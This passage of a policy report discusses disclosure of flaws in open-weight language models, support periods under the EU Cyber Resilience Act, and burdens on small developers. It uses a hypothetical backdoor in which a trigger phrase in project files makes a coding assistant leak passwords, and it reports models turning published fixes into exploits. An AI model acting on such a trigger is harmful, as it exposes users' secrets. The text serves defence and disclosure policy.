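Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on model B, a fine-tuned version of a popular base model, A. Hundreds of other people have also fine-tuned A. A researcher finds that a certain phrase in a project's files makes the assistant reveal the project's passwords. The seller does not name the model it uses, so she does not know that A or B is involved.

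She can therefore write only to the seller. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies in the seller's position either forward such reports to the model's developer or state publicly which models they depend on. But the seller should first remove the assistant's access to passwords, which protects its own customers even if nobody repairs the model.

Next, the seller has to find out where the fault lies. It tries the phrase on B outside the product, without any of the seller's instructions or tools. If B behaves normally, the fault is probably in the product. If B reacts, the seller tries the phrase on A. If A doesn't react, the flaw probably entered during fine-tuning, and the report should go to B's maker. If A does react, A's releaser and everyone who built on A have to know.

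The table gives one reasonable order for telling them. The days are only illustrative.

| Day | Who tells whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Researcher tells the seller | Protect the assistant's customers |
| 5 | Seller tells A's releaser and B's maker | Reproduce the flaw and look for a fix |
| 10 | Releaser tells the host | Identify affected derivatives and prepare warnings |
| 20 | Releaser tells the makers of the most-used derivatives and the largest hosting companies | Test the fix or a filter |
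| 45 | Releaser and host tell the public | Let everyone else act |

The releaser should check A's other sizes and versions before day 20, because a smaller model trained on A's answers could behave the same way. If the releaser has not replied by about day 20, the researcher or the seller can ask CERT/CC to take over, and CERT/CC can contact the host and the other companies itself.

The fourth step is the hardest. The host's tags may list 300 derivatives of A, and telling all their makers about the flaw is almost the same as publishing it. Anyone can join that list by uploading a derivative, so an attacker could do so to receive early warnings. The releaser therefore has to choose a few recipients who can protect many users, and the rest will learn of the flaw from the public advisory.

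Saini, in *Security and Vendor response*, criticises a similar arrangement in open-source software. Companies that use AI to find flaws have begun developing fixes privately and giving them to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public learns of the flaws. Saini warns that access to security will come to depend on subscriptions and memberships. The same could happen with open weights if large cloud companies were always told of flaws before small firms that run the model themselves. Keeping the private stage short limits the unfairness, and so does choosing recipients by how many people they can protect, whether or not they pay.

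If attackers are already using the phrase, this timetable is too slow. The Cyber Resilience Act may require the seller to alert the European authorities within 24 hours. Secrecy no longer protects the users under attack, so the releaser and the host should warn the public as soon as they can describe a useful precaution, even if they have not finished testing a fix.

### Attacks built from published fixes

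Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. To measure how quickly an open-weight model could exploit this, the research group Epoch AI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026.

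Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days, after the group had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier tests. Attacks on the latest versions needed a separate, unpublished flaw in addition to the published fixes. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which has since fixed it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Anthropic had already obtained comparable results with a closed model, which built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes and did the same for 8 of 21 Windows fixes without access to the source code.

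Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, and then to deliver them faster. A releaser can prepare the corrected weights, the compressed copies and the advisory in private, then publish them together. It can do much less to speed up delivery. Firefox now ships updates every week, but a deployer may keep an old model file for years, and an attacker can study the old and new files for as long as the old one stays in use.

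The difference between two sets of weights is harder to interpret than the difference between two versions of a program, because nobody can read the changed numbers as instructions, but it may still reveal something about the flaw. Kim and colleagues removed backdoors with an edit that leaves a simple mathematical difference between the old and new files, and this difference exposes the direction they removed. Whether an attacker could work back from that direction to the trigger is an open question, but a releaser should not assume that the trigger stays secret once the changed file is public.

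The worst choice would be to replace the file without saying why. An attacker who watches for changes would notice, while most deployers would have no reason to download the new version.

### Publishing when no fix will come

If a flaw will never be fixed, an embargo that lasts until there is a fix leaves deployers unaware of the flaw indefinitely. But publishing the flaw may give attackers a method that works on every copy in use, and the releaser cannot recall those copies.

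Some security engineers think secrecy has lost much of its value. When Filippo Valsorda led the security team for the Go programming language, he told new members to treat vulnerability reports as special because finders offered rare knowledge and kept it confidential. He now argues, in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), that maintainers and attackers can get the same findings from a language model. The difficult part is working out which findings are real, and attackers probably face that problem too.

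His argument is about software and only partly applies to model weights. Anyone can test a published model for common jailbreaks, so keeping one secret for months gains little. An attacker who has the weights can also strip out the safeguards and needs no jailbreak. Secrecy does protect people who use the model through an honest company's product, where an attacker can send prompts but cannot change the weights. It can also keep a planted backdoor from other attackers. Whoever planted it already knows the trigger, but others may never guess it, and they cannot simply have a language model read it out of the file.

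A releaser should therefore decide what to publish based on what deployers can do with it. For the backdoor in model A, a first notice could omit the trigger phrase and still name the affected versions, explain that the model may reveal secrets it can read, and advise deployers to remove its access to passwords. Deployers could act on this notice the same day, and an outside attacker would learn little more than that a trigger exists.

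If the releaser withholds the phrase, however, deployers cannot search their logs for it to see whether anyone has attacked them, and they cannot block it. Makers of derivatives cannot test whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor, or use the most effective removal methods, which need the trigger. If the releaser distributes a filter that looks for the phrase, anyone who inspects the filter may discover it. The phrase therefore has to become public eventually, and the question is how much time deployers need before it does.

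Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a similar division for jailbreaks. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period, but keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. This works better for a model that explains how to build a weapon than for one that leaks passwords, because nobody needs to see the dangerous answer to protect a product against it. For open weights, publication normally has to follow the waiting period, since a fix may not arrive.

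CERT/CC normally publishes software flaws 45 days after they are reported, whether or not a patch exists. The nearest example for open-weight models is CrowdStrike's report on DeepSeek-R1, which came out although no corrected version was available. It found that the model was more likely to write insecure code when a prompt mentioned certain topics, such as Tibet. A company writing software for Tibetan customers could switch to another model as soon as it read the report. An attacker gained less, because exploiting the flaw would have required getting one of those topics into a developer's prompt and then finding the weakness in the resulting code.

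A fixed date also prevents a releaser from staying silent because no fix exists. Anthropic's exception for flaws that nobody can fix quickly is reasonable for a power station that needs a year to replace its equipment. Applied to model weights, it could let the releaser keep most behavioural flaws secret indefinitely. It would be safer to allow an extension only while someone is preparing a specific protection, such as a filter, and to publish when that work ends.

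In some cases, even a general notice does harm. If testers find that an old open-weight model gives unusually good help with biological weapons, malicious users would learn from a warning which file to keep, while most deployers could only stop offering the model. The releaser should then tell the authorities, the host and the largest hosting companies privately, and publish little. This exception should stay narrow, because a releaser that wants to avoid embarrassment could describe almost any jailbreak as too dangerous to mention.

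### CVE numbers for model behaviour

An advisory is easier to find and share if the flaw has a CVE number. The CVE programme's definition, as quoted by Cattell and colleagues, covers a problem in software, firmware, hardware or a service component that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The hole in NVIDIA's NeMo library clearly meets this definition. A backdoor that reveals passwords arguably does too, because it harms confidentiality, provided that weights count as a software component. The weaker code that DeepSeek-R1 writes fits the definition poorly, because the model itself keeps working and the damage occurs later in a program that somebody else runs.

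In 2024 Cattell and colleagues knew of only two CVE numbers for machine-learning flaws. One was for an email filter whose scores helped outsiders copy its model, and the other was for a flaw that let an attacker run code through a language model. Researchers also found a way to get malicious files past Cylance's malware detector, which relies on a trained model. CERT/CC published a note about that flaw, but the flaw never received a CVE number.

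CERT/CC is now more open to such reports. Reports sent through FLARE-AI can enter VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. CERT/CC staff and a specialist AI team review the reports and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. Lauren McIlvenny of CERT/CC says it can issue both CVE numbers and its own notes. A note may be the better choice for a behaviour that does not meet the CVE definition, because it can describe the problem and the precautions without a CVE number. This was the case for Cylance.

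A vulnerability number alone would be less useful for a model than it is for software. Each entry in the US National Vulnerability Database should identify the affected product by a standard name, which lets a company use a scanning tool to check whether it has that product. Cattell and colleagues found no comparable naming system for models. A scanner set up to find a flawed model would miss the same flaw in a derivative whose file has a different name and contents. The entry would need a fingerprint for each affected file, and somebody would have to add new ones as people tested more derivatives.

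The database also gives each vulnerability a severity score. No single score would suit the backdoor in A, because the damage depends on what each product lets the model read, but an advisory could give separate ratings for typical uses. Cattell and colleagues planned a shared list of the ways people use models, which would help with these ratings. They also planned a catalogue of model flaws to accompany CVE.

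A CVE number does not prove that a flaw is real. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE entries from a single code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fake entries still reached the US database, one of them with the highest possible severity. Invented reports about model behaviour could be even harder to reject. An engineer can check whether a faulty line of code exists, but has to run a model many times to show that it does not misbehave as often as a report claims.

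In August 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, asked for ideas on modernising it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* presents one reply, proposing four structural changes to the CVE system. A redesign would be a good opportunity to let an entry identify a model file by its fingerprint and link it to known derivatives.

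## How long a releaser should support a model

People may find a flaw in a model years after its release, when its developers are working on something else. Software companies set a support period, after which they stop repairing a product. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to set one. This rule is a natural starting point for models, although developers replace models faster than most software and users can keep old weights indefinitely.

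### The five-year rule

Under Article 13(8) of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer sets its own support period, which must reflect how long the product is expected to be in use. The manufacturer must consider what users reasonably expect, the product's nature and purpose, and any EU law on how long such products should last. It may also consider how long competitors support similar products, whether the operating environment will still be available, and how long suppliers support the core components. The period must be at least five years, or the expected period of use if that is shorter. The manufacturer must record what it took into account and tell buyers the month and year in which support ends.

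Five years is the minimum support period, not the default, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance. A product that people will probably use for ten years needs a longer period. The Commission's March 2026 draft allowed a shorter period only where the expected use is "demonstrably shorter".

If the Act covers weights, a releaser with a manufacturer's duties might argue for a shorter support period on the grounds that nobody uses a language model for five years. It would need evidence of how long people use its models, because releasing a newer model does not show that people have stopped using the old one. It could also point to its competitors' short support periods, but if every releaser did so, they could all justify short periods by citing one another. The Commission can prevent this by setting a minimum for a product category when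 market surveillance data suggest that support periods are too short.

Stewards have no fixed support period. A foundation that stops supporting a project presumably stops being its steward. A manufacturer that closes down must first warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but stewards have no equivalent duty.

### New versions of the same product

The final guidance confirms that minor updates and bug fixes do not automatically restart the five years, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Software companies had feared that every small update would. Orrick reports that a substantial modification legally creates a new product, but that even then the manufacturer only has to reassess the support period, which is not automatically reset or extended. The security company Schutzwerk adds, in *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), that each substantially modified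 version needs its own support period. These accounts are compatible if the manufacturer has to state an end date for each such version but can sometimes keep the old date.

Further training that only fixes a vulnerability would normally leave the end date of a model's support period unchanged, while a new generation would need its own date. Orrick reports that variants with different components, configurations or functions count as distinct products, so different sizes of a model would probably need separate dates too.

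Article 13(10) lets a manufacturer fix only the latest version of its software if users of earlier versions can move to it free of charge and without additional costs for adapting their hardware and software. In one of the European Commission's draft examples, a company releases a substantially modified version of its business software every few months, much as AI developers release models. The company can stop fixing earlier versions before their declared support periods end, but it must keep its disclosure policy and continue to help people share information about vulnerabilities.

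Additional costs are burdens beyond what users normally expect from an update. The final guidance's examples, as quoted by Lewis Silkin, include "mandatory purchases of new hardware" and fundamental changes to the operating environment. The Commission's draft excludes staff time, routine testing and configuration.

The duty to fix vulnerabilities ends with the support period, but the duty to report exploited ones continues, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A manufacturer may therefore have to tell the authorities about attacks on a product it no longer repairs. Under the guidance, companies that build on an abandoned component also do not have to report the component's flaws to a maintainer if there is none.

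### What support could mean for a model

For ordinary software, support mainly means security updates. A model's releaser could offer several kinds of support, at very different costs.

| Kind of support | What the releaser needs |
|---|---|
| An open contact address | Someone who reads and answers reports |
| Advisories | The original files, and staff and hardware to reproduce a flaw |
| Fixes to loading code | An engineer who knows the code and can test it with current libraries |
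| A corrected checkpoint, meaning a new saved set of weights | Training tools, computing power and a full set of tests |
| A pointer to a successor | A newer model that users can adopt |

One contact address can serve every model a releaser has published. Advisories take more work, because someone has to confirm each flaw on the specific model, and an old model may no longer run on current libraries. Corrected checkpoints are the hardest to promise for long, because the team may have left and each new checkpoint needs testing for side effects as well as for the original flaw.

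A promise to support a model "until June 2028" is ambiguous, because one releaser might mean that it will answer email until then, while another might mean that it will retrain the model if necessary.

### Why a successor is not a patch

Developers want to release better models anyway, so many would prefer to deal with an old model's flaws by pointing users to the new one. Switching models can be much more work for deployers than installing a patch.

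IBM's *Foundation model lifecycle* recommends Granite 4.0 H Small as the replacement for the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3. The new model has 32 billion parameters, so at the same precision its weights take up about four times as much memory. It also combines the usual transformer design with another called Mamba. This architecture greatly reduces the memory needed while the model runs, but the deployer's software has to support it. A deployer with a small graphics processor could choose a smaller Granite 4.0 model instead, one of which is an ordinary transformer, but would have to check that the smaller model was good enough for its product.

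Derivatives do not carry over either. An adapter made for Granite 3.3 will not fit a network with different layers, so its maker would have to retrain it, assuming the training data still exist.

The new model will also answer differently, so deployers will have to repeat their own tests. Even a change too minor to count as a new version can alter a model's answers. IBM sometimes makes such changes to its hosted Granite models, and it warns that customers' applications will pick up any differences in the output.

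A successor may add features that a deployer doesn't want. Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities, came out in September 2025, and version 1.5 followed in July 2026. According to Hack Apertus, a series of programming events for the model, its developers trained version 1.0 further to make version 1.5, and added tool use and inputs other than text. A company that switched only to avoid a flaw in version 1.0 would have to test these additions or keep them turned off. The licence can also change between generations, so a company that chose a model for its Apache 2.0 licence may find that the next licence forbids its use of the model.

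These differences could prevent a releaser from relying on Article 13(10). If the successor needs a larger graphics processor, users face the kind of additional cost the guidance describes, and the releaser would have to keep fixing the old model. A model trained from scratch may not even count as a later version of the same product. Apertus 1.5 is more likely to count than Granite 4.0 because it builds on its predecessor's weights.

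### How long companies support models now

Developers replace models quickly. Granite 3.0 became available on IBM's platform in October 2024, Granite 3.2 in February 2025 and Granite 3.3 in April 2025. IBM launched Granite 4.0 in October 2025. Meta published Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4 between April 2024 and April 2025. Apertus, a public research project, released its two versions almost eleven months apart.

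Hosting services often retire models soon after their replacements arrive. The table lists some retirement dates for IBM's hosted service, taken from its current policy and an earlier version.

| Model | Available | Withdrawn | Approximate time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL (Google) | December 2023 | October 2025 | 22 months |
| Granite 13B Instruct v2 | December 2023 | October 2025 | 22 months |
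| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | March 2026 | 20 months |
| Granite 3.0 8B | October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 months |
| Granite 13B Chat v2 | November 2023 | February 2025 | 14 months |
| Granite 3.2 8B | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| Granite 3.3 8B | April 2025 | February 2026 | 10 months |

None of these models lasted two years. IBM withdrew all three Granite 3 models on the same day, so the newest was available for the shortest time. IBM promises to keep the old version of its own models for at least 90 days after an update, and gives at least 30 days' notice before removing another company's model.

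Withdrawing a hosted model forces customers to move to another, but a downloaded copy keeps working. IBM has a separate policy for software that customers install on their own machines. Under this policy, an older model can keep the same support as the latest ones for up to a year. After IBM withdraws the model, it no longer supports updates to it, but customers who have already installed it can keep using it and later load it again as a custom model.

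Retirement dates understate how long people use open weights. Google published Flan-T5 in October 2022, and IBM still offered it three years later. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and NVIDIA's *Application Layer Software* lists it in a package that NVIDIA plans to support until January 2027. These examples suggest that popular models stay in commercial use for at least two or three years. They don't show how many customers still used the models by then, or how long companies keep running their own copies.

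NVIDIA sells this package, called a production branch, to businesses. Each branch combines models with the software to run them and receives monthly updates for high-severity and critical software vulnerabilities for nine months. The current branch also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3 Nano. Customers on the October 2025 branch had to move when it expired in July 2026, according to NVIDIA's *End of Life Branches*. NVIDIA supports its long-term branch for three years, but the current edition contains only software, such as PyTorch, and no models.

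Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, supports each release of Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI for seven months and expects customers to upgrade to get fixes. The product includes IBM's Granite model, but Red Hat does not support people who use Granite outside the product. Red Hat ships and supports models from Meta, Mistral AI and others, which its *Validated model support levels* divides into two categories by how thoroughly the company has tested them.

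These companies make their promises to customers of a packaged product, so someone who downloads Granite or Llama from Hugging Face gets none of them. The promises also mainly cover the software around the weights. IBM comes closest to supporting a model's behaviour, since it periodically modifies Granite to improve performance or security, but it does not commit to fixing a particular flaw within a set time.

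Apertus's developers promise a different kind of continuing support in their use policy, which is quoted in *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum. They say they will regularly provide a file of hash values (short fingerprints of pieces of text) that users can apply as a filter to remove personal data from the model's answers after people have asked the developers to delete it. They strongly advise users to download a new copy every six months. The filter does not repair security flaws, but a releaser could distribute other protections in the same way without changing the weights.

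It is less clear that the arrangement works. In a copy of the model card on the site of the hosting company FriendliAI, Swiss AI tells users that "currently no output filter is provided" and asks them to check back regularly. Swiss AI may not have received any deletion requests that would require one. But the arrangement relies on users remembering to check, and a company that checked once and found nothing could easily miss the first filter.

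### Sixty models at once

A support period that is manageable for one model can be a heavy burden for a developer that releases many. Suppose a developer publishes three generations a year, each in four sizes. It adds 12 models a year, so with a five-year support period it will eventually be supporting 60 at once. A two-year period would reduce this to 24, and supporting only the latest generation would reduce it to four.

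Suppose also that testing one model for a reported flaw takes half a working day. A flaw in training data that the developer has reused for years could affect every generation of its models, so a single report might require testing them all.

| Policy | Models under support | Support for each model | Work to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 60 | 60 months | 30 working days |
| Two years | 24 | 24 months | 12 working days |
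| Latest two generations | 8 | 8 months | 4 working days |
| Latest generation only | 4 | 4 months | 2 working days |

The half-day figure is invented, and testing for some flaws would take far longer. The figures also leave out compressed copies. If the developer published two for each model, it would have to maintain 180 files under the five-year policy.

Supporting only the latest generation takes the developer little work, but users would lose support after four months, sooner than under Red Hat's seven-month or NVIDIA's nine-month policy. Many companies would barely have finished testing a model by the time its support ended. Two years of support would leave the developer with 24 models to maintain but give users time to plan a move to another model.

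The workload also depends on what the developer promises. Keeping a contact address open for 60 models takes little more work than for four, while correcting the weights of 60 could occupy a whole team. Under Article 13(10), if every user could switch to the latest generation without new hardware, the developer could limit fixes to four models while its disclosure policy still covered all 60.

### Fixed, declared or based on use

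A fixed minimum gives deployers the most certainty. A company that has to support its own product for five years could choose a model whose releaser will answer reports for just as long. Releasers could not compete by cutting support. However, the same period would apply to a student's experiment and a company's flagship model. A developer that had to support 60 models might publish fewer sizes, or stop publishing weights for minor models. There is good evidence of commercial use for only two or three years, so a five-year minimum for corrected checkpoints would be hard to justify. A minimum is easier to justify for contact and advisories, which cost less and remain useful for as long as anyone runs the model.

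If releasers declare their own support periods, each can promise what it has the resources to provide. A university could offer six months and a large company three years, and deployers could consider this before building on a model. Each declaration would have to state the kind of support as well as the end date so that deployers could compare models. However, a releaser could promise almost no support, and people who download a model for free have little bargaining power. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this by combining a declared period with a minimum, and by letting the Commission raise the minimum for particular products. A lighter rule for models could start with declarations alone and add a minimum only if most releasers chose very short periods.

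Support could instead continue for as long as enough people use a model. Developers could then focus on the old models that matter most and drop the many that nobody runs. Some hosts already decide this way. Under W&B's *Model Lifecycle*, the hosting service regularly reviews older models and may retire them to prioritise those most in demand. But a host can count requests on its own servers, whereas a releaser mostly sees downloads, which are a poor guide to use. The rule would also penalise a small team whose model became unexpectedly popular, and deployers would have no end date to plan around. The Act avoids these problems by basing the period on expected use, which the manufacturer estimates before it sells the product.

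The least demanding option is to require a notice that support has ended. Almost any releaser, including a hobbyist, could post one, and companies would learn from it that they must handle further flaws themselves. The notice would not fix any flaws, and a releaser could comply by declaring a model unsupported on the day it came out. Even that would be more useful to a deployer than silence, because an abandoned model and a maintained one can look the same on a host's website.

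It is safer to announce the date support will end when the model is released, because a releaser that waits until it loses interest or runs out of money may never publish a notice. The notice also has to reach people who downloaded the model long ago. IBM attaches a warning to the output of a hosted model that it plans to withdraw, and it may block further training of that model while still letting customers use it. The library that loads downloaded weights could show a similar warning.

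A releaser can end support for a model without deleting the old weights. Article 13(11) of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers keep public archives of old software if they clearly inform users about the risks of running unsupported versions. Researchers may need the original weights to study a flaw, and makers of derivatives may need them to check whether their own models inherited it.

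## Effects on non-commercial developers

Even a modest promise, such as answering vulnerability reports for two years, requires someone to be available for that long. A company can assign an employee, but a hobbyist, a university group or a small non-profit may have nobody left to do the job once the people who made the model have moved on.

### Hobbyists, academic groups and non-profits

Hobbyists mostly publish versions of existing models that they have adapted to a particular language or writing style, or to run on a laptop. They usually can't correct the base model, but many people may use their versions.

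Academic groups publish models with their papers, and the leading machine-learning conferences encourage this. The student who trained the model often graduates soon afterwards.

Non-profits vary more in how they are organized. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an openly available large language model, and worked for nearly three years before becoming a legal entity. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the OLMo models, employs its own researchers, so it could handle vulnerability reports much as a small company would.

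Small developers make much of what people use. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a 2023 submission also signed by GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future, covers the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub. Individuals owned nine of them, academic organisations and startups owned another nine, and large technology companies owned two. Many of these projects were software rather than models, and some of the startups were presumably commercial.

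### When the grant runs out

Research grants usually fund projects with an end date. BigScience, which trained the BLOOM model on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, lasted a year and brought together more than 1,200 researchers in over 30 working groups. A project like this has plenty of expertise while it runs, but afterwards the researchers return to their own institutions, none of which has agreed to maintain the model. 0DIN's bounty programme covers BLOOM, so it could pay someone for finding a flaw that no one is responsible for fixing.

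Developers who trained a model on granted computing time may lack the hardware to investigate a vulnerability report after the grant ends. BLOOM, for example, has 176 billion parameters, so loading it at its original precision takes about 350 gigabytes of memory. A former member of the project who received a report might need a new grant to check whether it was true. EleutherAI and its co-signatories pointed out that open collaborations usually don't control the computers they train on.

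Some research models should also stay as they are. EleutherAI's Pythia suite consists of 16 language models trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 saved checkpoints each (2,464 sets of weights in total), so that researchers can study how models change during training. A duty to correct every published model would defeat this purpose, because a corrected checkpoint would no longer be comparable with the others. A notice on the suite's page would warn anyone who wanted to build a product on it.

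### What the OpenSSF survey measured

*2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports that 66% of 843 respondents were "not familiar at all" or only "slightly familiar" with the Cyber Resilience Act in January 2026. The 66% figure has been widely reported, and the summary of *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) describes that share of open-source practitioners as "unready and unaware". However, the survey question behind the figure was only about familiarity, not readiness.

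A year earlier the figure was 62% of 685 respondents. With samples of this size, a rise of four points could easily be due to chance. Lawson also suggests that the second survey reached new audiences, particularly in North America. Neither sample was random, since the Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its subscribers, partner communities and social media.

The 843 respondents included employees of very large companies, so the answers of 109 non-commercial developers are more useful here. Of these, 61% did not know whether the Act affected them, and 13% believed that it applied to their contributions. At most about a quarter could have known that the Act does not apply to non-commercial development. Still, 58% said they would continue contributing as usual, and 59% said clear information would reassure them. They answered before the European Commission published its draft guidance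 in March and the final version in July, so some of the confusion may have cleared up.

The survey covered software, and awareness is probably lower among people who publish models. A hobbyist who uploads fine-tuned models is less likely than a Linux Foundation subscriber to keep up with EU product law, and would find less guidance because it is not settled whether weights count as software.

Of the manufacturers surveyed, 51% relied passively on open-source projects to fix security flaws in the components they used. The Act makes those manufacturers responsible for their own products, but many of them will presumably keep waiting for volunteers to fix the flaws. An exemption protects volunteers from the authorities, but it doesn't stop companies from asking them for fixes.

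### More reports than people to read them

The best-documented case of overload is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Companies that buy support contracts pay for him to work on it full time, so curl is better off than most volunteer projects.

Through 2025, curl received a growing number of worthless AI-written reports, and on 1 February 2026 the project closed its bug bounty. The reports then improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that almost all involved some help from AI, and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. Of the remaining reports, more than before pointed to ordinary bugs. Developers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel,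 told him they saw the same trend.

Valid vulnerability reports take more work than invalid ones, because after verifying the claim somebody has to judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and write an advisory. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg spent most of his time on them. *The pressure* (2026) reports twelve confirmed vulnerabilities halfway through a single release cycle, a record for the project, and describes his wife's worry about his hours. Nobody had found a high-severity vulnerability in curl since 2023.

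*curl summer of bliss* (2026) then announced that the maintainers would ignore all vulnerability reports during July, except those from customers with support contracts. Because curl assigns its own CVE numbers, it is supposed to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. When the CVE programme reminded Stenberg of this, he replied that curl could ignore them anyway, and that the programme could assign a number itself in an emergency. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that no emergency occurred and that several other projects also took a break.

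Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted only seven reports in the first week after reopening, although the maintainers had expected a backlog. One of the seven was a real vulnerability, of low severity. By October curl had 22 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, and one was serious enough that the project moved the release forward by a few weeks. The break may have been partly lucky, because that vulnerability would have waited a month if someone had found it on 1 July.

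Other organisations have stopped paying for reports, for different reasons. In October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for flaws in its open-source software until 2027, because most of the automated reports it received were invalid. The programme had paid up to $31,337 for a flaw (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The suspension did not affect a separate programme for flaws closely linked to Google's AI products.

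The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund jointly, has paused its payouts. HackerOne, which runs it, said AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, relied on that money and had to pause its own rewards, according to the project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

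Ending payments for vulnerability reports may discourage people who send junk in the hope of a reward. Curl's reports improved after it stopped paying, but AI tools were also getting better, and Stenberg's figures cannot separate the two effects. Ending payments does not help with a flood of valid reports, and large projects still get plenty of junk. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

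Submissions to the US National Vulnerability Database rose by nearly a third between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Lawson reports that published CVEs across some 14,000 open-source projects rose by 394% over the same period, but this figure probably exaggerates the growth. It adds up vulnerabilities across all repositories, so a flaw in a shared component may be counted many times, and the Linux Foundation had also begun tracking more projects.

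No comparable figures exist for reports about models. A flood of reports is possible, since anyone can have an AI system try thousands of prompts on a downloaded model and write up every success. These reports could also take longer to check than reports about code. If a model received seven reports a week, as curl did in August, and each took half a day to test, one person would spend three and a half days a week on them. Most models will never attract that many reports, but a popular one could, even if it has only one maintainer.

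### What developers feared from the AI Act

The 2023 submission by EleutherAI and others responded to the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which would have placed the same duties on every developer of a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks). The signatories thought the biggest obstacle for a volunteer project would be a quality management system, because it needs dedicated staff who know both the law and the technology. They also worried about the cost of independent auditors and asked who would keep a model's documentation for ten years when the collaboration that made it had never been a formal organisation. They predicted that such rules would concentrate AI development further.

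Lawmakers dropped most of this for open models without systemic risk, whose developers generally need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. In some respects, this is less than the signatories had offered, since they had accepted risk assessment and technical documentation as a baseline for every foundation model on the market. They wrote that any successful open-source project needs documentation anyway.

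The submission is therefore poor evidence of how the final Act affects small developers, though it is better evidence of which duties they find hard. The signatories objected most to duties that need permanent staff or an outside contractor, or that outlast the project. A long support period for a model would have all of these problems.

The AI Act's research exemption may not cover a model that academics publish for anyone to download. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* points out that an online demonstration can also turn a model into an AI system. If the system falls into a high-risk category, such as screening job applicants, its developers must manage its risks for as long as it exists, even after the paper is published. Universities can be fined under the Act, and most researchers have neither the time nor the legal knowledge to work out whether they are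 at risk.

### Whether anyone has stopped publishing

Critics of duties after release predict that small developers will publish fewer models, keep them out of the EU, publish anonymously, or leave the field to large companies. There seems to be no documented case of a non-commercial developer doing any of these because of a duty to handle vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence against the predictions, because hardly any such duties apply to non-commercial developers yet, and those for stewards begin only in December 2027.

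The most plausible prediction is that non-commercial developers will release fewer models. A student who is unsure of the law can leave the weights on a university server, and nobody will notice. Developers would probably stop releasing minor models and intermediate checkpoints first, since these bring the least recognition. The closest evidence is a survey in which 58% of non-commercial software developers planned to carry on as usual and many of the others were hesitant or undecided, though survey answers are an uncertain guide to what people will do.

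Large companies have already kept some models out of the EU. In 2024 Meta did not license its multimodal Llama 3.2 models to people or companies based there, and Tencent excluded the EU from the licence for its Hunyuan-Large model. Both decisions came before the Cyber Resilience Act entered into force. A hobbyist could easily copy such a clause, but it would not stop Europeans from downloading the model. The licence would also no longer be open source, so the hobbyist could lose the exemptions that require an open-source licence.

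A duty that applied to any identifiable releaser would give people a reason to publish under a pseudonym. Users would then be worse off than with no duty, because anyone who found a vulnerability would have nobody to report it to. It would be hard to tell whether a law had increased anonymous publication, which is already common on model-sharing platforms.

The prediction that these duties will concentrate model development in large companies is the hardest to test. Training a large model already costs more than most non-profits can raise, so large companies would dominate whatever the law required. Duties that take the same amount of time for every developer make this somewhat worse. Spending twenty working days a year on vulnerability handling is negligible for a company with 500 engineers, but it takes about a tenth of the working year for a researcher who maintains a model alone.

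### Exemptions and thresholds

Lawmakers could spare small developers in several ways. The table applies five possible rules to three releasers, each with a widely used model.

| Rule | Hobbyist | Non-profit with ten staff | Company that releases through a small non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt individuals | Exempt | Full duties | Full duties for the non-profit |
| Exempt non-commercial releases | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, unless the law counts the company's income |
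| Waive fines for non-commercial releasers | Duties without fines | Duties without fines | Duties without fines, unless the law counts the company's income |
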